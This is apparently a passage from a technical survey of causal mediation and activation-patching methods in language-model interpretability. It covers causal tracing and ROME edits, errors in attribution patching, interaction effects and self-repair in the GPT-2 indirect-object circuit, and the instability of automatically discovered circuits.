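Noising is currently the default, according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, and the choice of method affects which components look important. They ranked GPT-2's attention heads by both methods on the gender-bias task and found a rank correlation of 0.603, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

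Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, deliberately chose the total version. They studied whether models notice that "Mia and Lin laughed" implies "Mia laughed", while "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" may describe something the two did only together. Their outcome y is the odds that the model rejects the inference. They swap the verb phrase and then put a neuron back to its original value:

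log(y swapped / y original) = log(y swapped / y put back) + log(y put back / y original)

The left side is the total effect, and the right side is the indirect effect plus the direct effect. The two sides are always equal, however nonlinear the network is, because "y put back" cancels. But this split attributes the whole interaction to the neuron.

### What to patch

Researchers also have to decide which mediator to patch. Mueller and colleagues compare the options, from whole layers to features that a separate model has to learn:

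| Mediator | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, or its MLP or attention output | There are few of them, so even slow methods can test each one | It carries many kinds of information, and patching it often has side effects |
| Neuron | It is the smallest natural unit, and researchers can test every one | Many neurons respond to several unrelated things |
| Attention head | There are far fewer heads than neurons, and they capture relationships between words | A head often has several roles, and other heads may compensate when it is removed |
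| Set of neurons | It can capture a concept that several neurons encode together | With n neurons there are 2ⁿ possible sets |
| Subspace | It can capture a concept spread across neurons in any proportions | Finding it takes labelled data and a hypothesis, or a lot of computation |
| Learned feature (a single direction) | It often matches one concept that people can name | There are infinitely many directions, and finding the right one means training extra parameters |

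A *direction* is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times one neuron plus 0.8 times another. A *subspace* consists of one or more directions. Models seem to store more concepts than they have neurons. They can do this by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few directions at a time, which would explain why single neurons are hard to label.

A common way to find such directions is to train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds the activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Training it can reveal patterns in the activations but doesn't test what they cause, so researchers still have to patch the features. Even a good dictionary may miss concepts that don't fit on a single direction. Some models, for example, represent the days of the week as a circle.

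Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing a mediator that suits the goal. A layer is a sensible place to start when nobody knows where a computation happens, but studying a layer reveals little about how the computation works.

Patching a subspace has an additional problem, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls an interpretability illusion. Suppose an MLP's output has two coordinates, and later layers use only the second. The output is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Replacing the whole output in run A with its value from run B doesn't affect later layers, because the second coordinate stays at zero.

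Now suppose a search has picked out the diagonal direction, which mixes the two coordinates equally. The researcher changes A's output only along this diagonal until its position there matches B's, which gives (0, −1). The second coordinate now has a value it doesn't have on either prompt, and the model's answer changes. The diagonal looks like an important mediator even though the MLP played no part in the original behaviour.

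The paper found a real case of the illusion in GPT-2, using sentences in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. One direction in an MLP layer seemed to encode the position of the names, but earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Patching the whole layer as well as the direction is a useful check. The paper argues that the illusion is less likely for subspaces of the running state, to which every component adds its output.

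### Gender bias, facts and arithmetic

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in 2020. They tested five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to about 1.6 billion parameters. To study neurons, they combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts like "The nurse said that". To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They changed "she" to "he" and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming".

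In GPT-2 small, the average total effect on the profession prompts was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. Most of the effect was concentrated in a small part of the network. Patching 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads selected came from layers 4 and 5. Patching about 4% of the neurons, mostly in the word embeddings and the first layer, matched the effect of patching all the neurons.

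Effect sizes depend heavily on the score. A ratio becomes very large when the model starts out almost certain, and the average effect in GPT-2 small was 129 for professions stereotyped as female but 15 for those stereotyped as male. Vig and colleagues found similar patterns with other scores and in other models of the same general type, but models like BERT, which fill in missing words rather than continue a text, gave mixed results.

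#### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising to look for where a model stores facts. They called the method *causal tracing*. The clean prompt might be "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" so that the model could no longer identify the subject. They then restored one internal state at a time to its clean value and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" each restoration recovered.

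Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. A strong effect in the last layers just before the answer was expected, but the effect at this early site in the middle of the network was new. Restoring MLP outputs alone at the early site brought back 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs alone brought back only 1.6.

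Meng and colleagues also tested which path the information takes by restoring a state in a low layer while freezing the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. The restored state then lost its effect, while states restored in higher layers lost little of theirs. Freezing attention instead made no such difference. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

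As a further test, they edited the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP's second weight matrix W as a lookup table. A key k represents the subject, and the product Wk is the information the table returns. ROME finds a new value v that makes the model give a different answer, then changes W so that Wk = v while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible. For example, it can make the model write that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine.

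In tests on GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more likely than the true one in practically all cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had found the early site.

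#### Separating the numbers from the result

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) applied patching to questions like "How much is 25 plus 7?". They mainly studied GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and repeated the work on three other models. They patched the MLP and attention outputs from one question into a run on another, then measured how far the probabilities shifted from the second question's answer to the first's.

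The strongest effects were in the first MLP at the numbers, in attention layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and in the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token. These effects alone don't show what each part contributes, because patching an activation from "25 plus 7" into "14 plus 19" carries over both different numbers and a different result.

Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effect of the MLPs around layer 20 fell sharply, while the attention layers with the strongest effects stayed roughly the same. This suggests that attention carries the numbers to the end of the question and the late MLPs produce the result. They also trained Pythia, a smaller model, on questions with three numbers. It reached about 40% accuracy, and the effect in the late MLPs appeared only after this training, which further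 supports this interpretation.

### Does the traced location tell us where to edit?

Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the two also agree for individual facts. If they do, and tracing finds one fact at layer 6 and another at layer 18, an edit at layer 6 should work better on the first.

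"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) used ROME to edit 652 facts that GPT-J knew, editing each one at several layers. It measured an edit's success as the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, success had a correlation of −0.13 with the causal tracing effect. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

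Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But this can't account for all the results. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer for a subject obscured by noise, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

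Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, a successful edit to a layer isn't evidence that the fact was stored there. In their view, tracing shows which states carry a fact during a run, but not where to change the weights. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average. They tested only short English prompts, on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

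Later work has responded in several ways:

- **A mechanism for edits in the "wrong" place.** *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, the kind that ROME makes. An edit could therefore work like the diagonal patch, by switching on a pathway that the model wasn't using for that fact.
- **A different way of locating facts.** *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that it matters which mechanism researchers look for. On three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, edits aimed at the components that look up a fact were more robust than edits aimed at components chosen for their effect on the output. The old answers were harder to bring back with reworded prompts or retraining.
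- **Agreement in other types of model.** In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), the layers and word positions with higher tracing effects also gave better edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked words rather than write from left to right. The correlation across layers between tracing and edit success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream.
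- **Sensitivity to wording.** *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three different prompts and got layers 12, 16 and 20. The traces tended to point to a similar region, but not to one layer.

The positive results for audio and diffusion models come from comparing layers and positions overall, as Meng and colleagues did, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues' finding about individual facts. Tracing may help choose a region of the network to edit, but there is only weak evidence that it can identify the best layer for a particular fact.

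### Replacing patches with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. That is manageable for 144 attention heads, but some models have tens of thousands of neurons in a single layer. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together. Let M be the score, a the component's activation in the original run, and δ the change that the patch would make. The exact effect and its estimate are:

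exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) measures how fast the score changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass, the calculation developers use in training, gives the gradient for every component. The researcher also needs the activations from the two prompts to calculate δ, but doesn't need any patched runs. Mueller and colleagues note that the method is not strictly causal, because nobody carries out the intervention.

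The estimate assumes that the score follows a straight line all the way to the patched value. Take a score that follows an S-shaped curve, M(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ), which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends:

| Patch | Exact effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From a = 6 to a = −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 |
| From a = 0 to a = 8 | +0.50 | +2.00 |

In the first row, the original run is on a flat part of the curve, so the gradient is almost zero and the estimate misses nearly the whole effect. In the second, the run is on the steepest part, and the estimate is four times too large.

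Both errors occur in real models. Attention uses a function called softmax to divide a head's attention among the tokens, and this function is nearly flat when almost all the attention goes to one token. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution patching therefore missed many important components. It fixes this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found the opposite error, with estimates about twice as large as the exact effects. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact scores, but the method still did better than an existing automated search for circuits.

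Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the network after the patched component. They write it as:

exact effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the score curves as the activation changes. The relevant curvature is that of all later computation combined. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it, so correcting for the component's own curvature made the estimates worse.

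The ½ δᵀHδ term takes little enough compute to calculate for selected components. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score, where a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. The first patch in the table scores about 4, which suggests the estimate is unreliable. Adding the term moves that estimate only from −0.02 to −0.10, still far from the exact −0.88, because the curve changes shape along the way. Splitting the patch into eight equal steps and correcting each one gives −0.89. On Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%.

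Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution patching's errors on a single prompt often have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, take the median error and add it to the estimates for components they haven't measured. They use the remaining computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same total computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates.

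Each component's errors also recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues learned each component's typical error from separate prompts and corrected for it, which reduced the error in average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79%. This correction needs no exact patches on the prompts under study, but the typical errors have to be learned from the same task, and it takes a few thousand prompts before the method saves more computation than the initial measurements use.

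## Why one component's score depends on the others

In the background section's table of four outcomes, denoising the mediator gives 1 and noising it gives 4. The difference of 3 is the interaction, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two scores always differ by this amount:

noising score = denoising score + interaction

A noising score therefore includes the whole of any effect that the component produces only together with the rest of the model. If this interaction is negative, the score understates the effect the component can have on its own.

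### Where the interaction comes from

Each component only adds its output to the running state, or *residual stream*, so information can always bypass it. Patching a component changes its output but not the information that bypasses it. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the two, so the effect of changing one usually depends on the other.

The S-shaped curve from the last section, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), can stand in for the later layers. Suppose that switching from the corrupted prompt to the clean one adds 4 to z through the component and another 4 through the route around it:

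| Value of z on the corrupted prompt | Neither change | One change | Both changes | Denoising score | Noising score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.12 | −0.64 |
| −6 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 | +0.64 |

The component adds 4 in both rows. In the first row, either change alone is nearly enough for a high score, so the component looks important when researchers restore it and almost irrelevant when they remove it. In the second row, a high score requires both changes, so the component looks almost irrelevant when they restore it and important when they remove it.

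Vaidyanathan and colleagues express the interaction as:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives from the last section, averaged over the states between the four runs. The interaction is zero if either change is zero, or if the effects of the two changes add up, as they do when the later layers are linear over that range. It tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar.

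The experiments fit this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by both scores and found that agreement depended on how much the corrupted prompt differed from the clean one:

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation in GPT-2 small | Lower value in a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a verb agree with its subject | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 | |
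| Choosing between two names | The names swap places | 0.919 | |
| Choosing between two names | Three unrelated names replace them | 0.509 | 0.15 (GPT-2 medium) |
| Completing a range of years | The first year ends in 01 | 0.513 | 0.10 (GPT-2 XL) |

This also explains why Vig and colleagues had earlier found that the two scores were nearly equal for attention heads. They assumed that there was no interaction, but their prompts for that experiment differed by one pronoun.

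Interactions are mostly absent from models built with Tracr, a popular program for making test models. Tracr compiles human-written code into a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance and can check whether a search method finds it. The compiled model stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. An interaction can arise only if an operation reads both the patched variable and something else that differs between the prompts, for example when it compares two counts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs and found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. A method that does well on these models may still fail on trained ones, where interactions are common.

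### The indirect object circuit

A *circuit* is a small set of model components said to carry out a particular behaviour. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model can find it by detecting that "John" occurs twice and predicting the other name.

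They measured performance by the difference between the two names' *logits*, the numbers that a model computes for each possible next word before turning them into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts. The corrupted prompts used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads as doing most of the task:

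| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a name to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect that "John" has already appeared |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the repetition by another route, with the help of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
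| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

They found the backups when they removed all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now supplied the name. (They "removed" a head by replacing its output with an average over corrupted prompts.)

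Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both scores for every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. The names below give the layer and the head, counting from zero, so L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9:

| Head | Group | Denoising score (rank) | Interaction | Noising score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
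| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| L8H10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 (7) | +0.706 | 0.960 (4) |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | +1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run (denoising) raises the logit difference more than restoring any other head does, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) has little effect because the rest of the model still gives "Mary" the higher logit. The two results differ even more for L9H6, which ranks as the second most helpful head under denoising but looks like one of the most harmful under noising.

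The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Removing them from a clean run hurts performance a lot, but restoring one of them in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because its signal is useful only when the heads that act on it are also working on the clean prompt.

Each ranking therefore misses a different group. The four backups that most resemble name movers rank between 4 and 12 under denoising, but between 15 and 128 under noising. Noising puts all nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads in its top 26, while denoising includes only one of them. Together, the two top-26 lists contain 23 of the circuit's 26 heads, along with at least 12 heads from outside the circuit. The three missing circuit heads are easy to spot because they have some of the most negative scores in both rankings.

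More similar prompts make the rankings agree, but they can hide part of the circuit. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, a name is still repeated, so patching barely disturbs the heads that detect repetition. None of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 under noising, including L5H5, which ranked second with the unrelated names.

### Removing several heads at once

Researchers often add the highest-scoring heads to a circuit one by one, then remove everything else to test whether the circuit still works. Even exact scores for single heads can't predict the result, because the heads also interact with each other. For two groups of heads, A and B:

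effect of removing both = effect of removing A + effect of removing B + interaction between A and B

With more groups, there is an extra term for every possible combination of them.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the circuit's 26 heads from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. These effects sum to 6.19, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, less than removing the circuit alone. The same happened on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone.

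This complicates the usual test of a circuit. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance with the other heads removed, but a circuit that leaves out important backup heads can score just as well. They therefore also tested *completeness*, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform about equally well after losing the same heads. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. The gap in performance was small for random subsets and whole groups of heads. But when they searched for subsets that produced large gaps, they found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so even this carefully studied circuit is incomplete.

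### Self-repair

The backup name movers are an example of *self-repair*, in which removing one part of a model changes what later parts contribute and so reduces the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect*.

"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts. For each prompt, it removed one layer's output and measured how much every later layer then contributed to the logit of the model's preferred word. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower that logit also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

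Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components, which would reward a network for being robust.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components behind self-repair are active even before another component fails, although the term "backup" suggests they are idle until then. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal from these neurons in steps, from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite answer, and measured the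 contribution of 81 later neurons and directions.

Of the 81 contributions, 68 changed roughly in a straight line as the signal changed, and lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well. A component that switches on only when the signal gets weak enough should do nothing new before that point. Of the 68, 52 were what Ahmad and colleagues call *counterweights*, which oppose the main signal and weaken along with it. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed roughly in a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The main experiment covers only one kind of question, but it shows that apparent repair doesn't require anything to switch on.

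A model can appear to repair itself even when its components don't interact. Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score and a later one always subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds. Removing the first component lowers the score by only 2 points, which looks like repair. But restoring it also raises the score by 2 points, so noising and denoising agree and the interaction is zero. A linear offset like this can explain why removing a layer does less damage than its direct contribution would suggest. It can't explain why L9H9 scores 2.575 by one method and 0.294 by the other, because that difference requires some nonlinearity.

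A negative interaction doesn't prove that a head is a backup either. L10H10 has one and behaves much like a name mover, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its effect hardly changed when the name movers were removed. The noising score of L10H2, whose own interaction is close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. A head's interaction with the whole model doesn't show which other heads are involved, so researchers have to test the groups together.

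Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that in models compressed to 4 bits per weight, other components made up for part of the damage to heads. When the study removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, it measured 0.97 logits of repair. Some of this came from heads that normally suppress the answer and now suppressed it less, and 0.51 came from the net response of all the other heads and MLPs.

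### Causes that hide each other

A simple test of causation asks whether the effect would have happened without the cause. This test fails when an effect has more than one sufficient cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same time. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this test neither rock caused it to break. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. In the related case of *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed.

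*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that the same problem affects any method that tests a network's components one at a time. In the first row of the S-curve table, for example, two neurons each add 4. Removing either one lowers the score by only 0.12, but removing both lowers it by 0.88. A researcher who keeps only components with an effect above, say, 0.2 would discard both neurons.

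Backup heads are cases of preemption, which Mueller considers easier to find than overdetermination because researchers can remove the components they already know about and see which others then matter. With overdetermination, they have no such starting point. Mueller recommends both removing a component where it is active and adding its signal where it is not. This works in the S-curve example, where restoring either neuron alone raises the score by 0.76.

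Researchers can miss redundant components even when each has a measurable effect, because they typically keep only components whose effect passes a threshold. Mueller accepts that redundant components usually do have some effect, since effects in neural networks come in degrees, and that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model. If models store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, researchers may also miss those kinds more often.

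Partial redundancy does occur. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied prompts in which GPT-2 small has to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. Removing the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and removing the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. Earlier work on this circuit had not tested the MLPs in combination.

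### Using the interaction, and what it costs to control for it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard the interaction as a useful diagnostic rather than an error to eliminate. A large interaction indicates that a component's score depends on the choice of prompts, and that ranking components one by one may miss part of the mechanism. They compare it to a finding in epidemiology that drinking alcohol seemed to raise the risk of a stomach infection in younger people and lower it in older people, a difference that a single average effect would have hidden.

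Measuring the interaction for one component takes only a noising run and a denoising run in addition to the two unpatched runs. Finding out which other components are responsible is much harder, because the only methods guaranteed to account for every interaction have to search through combinations of components, which is impossible for a large model.

Researchers who already know the main components can search for backups with only a few runs per head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each remaining head matters before and after removing the known ones, and looks for heads whose effect grows. In the indirect object circuit, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The paper also proves that no score based on testing single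 components in the intact model can always tell a completely idle backup from an irrelevant component. However, the method depends on starting with the right heads. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage, but the success rate fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to do without that prior knowledge. One of their ideas is to hold some later components at their original values so that those components can't compensate. In the indirect object circuit, ordinary noising gives the backups as a group a score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. With this restriction, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

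The search method JuntaLearner starts by removing large sets of heads together, then gradually identifies the smaller sets that matter. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact noising of every head. However, its circuits were hardly better than those found by ranking heads by their exact noising scores. Across 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 out of 1 for how much of the behaviour disappeared when researchers removed the circuit, and the ranking scored 0.64. Tuning JuntaLearner separately for each task raised its score only to 0.67. Holding all the eligible later components fixed made the circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, holding them fixed helped find heads specific to one task, but the circuits accounted for less of the behaviour.

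## Whether the circuits found are stable and unique

Wang and colleagues worked out the indirect object circuit largely by hand. Many later studies use automated searches, which score every connection between components on a set of prompts, average the scores and keep the strongest connections. Because the prompts are a sample, a second researcher who wrote different ones for the same task would get somewhat different scores, and perhaps a different circuit.

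Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuits found differ from one sample of prompts to another. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. They used three tasks mentioned earlier: choosing between two names, completing a range of years, and making a verb agree with its subject. For each model and task, they made 100 *bootstrap resamples* of the prompts and ran the search again on each one. A bootstrap resample has as many prompts as the original set, but the researcher draws them at random with replacement, so some appear several times and about a third don't appear at all. Statisticians use this to estimate how much a result would vary if they collected the data again.

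### How much the circuits vary

The variation starts with the scores of individual connections, or *edges*. For two of the tasks in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of every edge by patching it exactly on every prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was about half its average. When they estimated the effects from gradients instead, as most searches do to save time, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

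Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. If the standard deviation across prompts equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts still leaves a standard error of 10% of the mean. That hardly matters for the strongest edges, but edges near the search's cut-off can move in or out of the circuit with each new sample.

To compare two circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the *Jaccard index*:

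J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with nothing in common score 0. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 edges score 72 / 128 = 0.56. The table gives the average over all pairs of circuits, and the last column gives the share of prompts on which a resampled circuit, running alone, disagreed with the full model:

| Task | Model | Overlap after resampling | Overlap after paraphrasing | Error after resampling |
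|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Names | Llama | 0.39 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Names | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.74 | 69% |
| Years | Llama | 0.42 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Years | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | | 8% |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | | 80% |
| Agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | | 75% |

The mean overlap was 0.561 after resampling, 0.799 after paraphrasing and 0.790 with fresh prompts from the same generator. The agreement prompts were too simple to paraphrase, so the resampling and paraphrasing averages cover different tasks. On the five combinations that have both figures, resampling gives only 0.43, so the gap is wider than the overall averages show. Méloux and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the particular edges the search selects.

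On the names and agreement tasks, the resampled Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on at least about two thirds of prompts. They were poor circuits, so their instability is only weak evidence that good circuits are unstable. The results for years are more worrying, because those circuits matched the model on about four fifths of prompts and two of them still had average overlaps of only 0.42 and 0.33. GPT-2 small, the model on which researchers developed many of these methods, gave the most stable circuits.

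Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. They stress that this threshold is tentative. Of the eight combinations in the table, only the agreement circuit in GPT-2 small meets it.

The analyst's settings can affect the circuit more than the sample does. For the years task in Llama Instruct, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of the search on the same data. The median circuit, which they used as the reference, had 28 edges. It came from summing the scores over prompts and using average activations as replacement values. Taking the median score instead, and using activations from the corrupted prompts, gave a circuit of 10 edges. Its overlap with the reference was 0.086, which implies that the two circuits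 shared three of their 35 distinct edges. The overlap was low partly because the circuits differed in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36. But the two circuits had almost the same error, 19% and 20%, so error alone would give little reason to prefer either.

The searches do, however, select edges from the same small region of the network, although the edges they keep within it vary. Méloux and colleagues pooled 330 circuits that they had found for the years task in GPT-2 small under varying settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit, and just a handful appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

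Méloux and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. All the circuits came from one family of gradient approximations. They expect other methods to have similar trouble because those also average over a sample and apply a cut-off, but they didn't test this. The three tasks follow fairly strict rules, and circuits for open-ended writing might behave differently. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so a few important edges could be stable while the minor ones vary.

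### Attempts to make circuits more stable

Better methods can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts each, drawn from a larger set. The circuits found by its method, CEAP, were more consistent than those found by the standard gradient method and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. The paper also found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so it searched each template separately. If that is right, part of the instability comes from averaging over prompts that the model handles differently.

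*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes similar evidence from the indirect object task, where the circuits for different templates fall into "prompt families". It also cites research that tracked circuits through the training of the Pythia models. Individual components changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and tended to recur in models of different sizes. Two circuits that share few edges could therefore still carry out the same algorithm.

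*CIRCUS* (2026) uses disagreement between searches to classify a circuit's edges. It runs the search under many settings and counts how often each edge appears. Edges that nearly always appear form the core, and the method classes the rest as contingent or as noise. The counts depend on which settings the analyst chose, and the tests covered only short factual prompts on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

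*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports much higher stability, with a mean overlap of 0.973 between circuits from 40 runs with different random seeds, and proves that its circuits are stable under a limited number of changes to the dataset. But the models were image classifiers, and changing the seed is a different test from resampling the prompts, so the 0.973 isn't comparable with the 0.561 for language models.

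Even a stable search may not have found the only circuit. If two circuits explain a behaviour equally well, a search can return the same one every time because of how it breaks ties.

### When several explanations pass every test

Instability and non-uniqueness can look the same in the results but have different remedies. More prompts or better approximations may reduce instability. Non-uniqueness is a failure of identification, so two incompatible circuits that both meet the criteria will still meet them with unlimited data. The log without difficulty labels had the same problem, since either model could have been the better one. Méloux and colleagues note that high instability is consistent with non-uniqueness but doesn't prove it.

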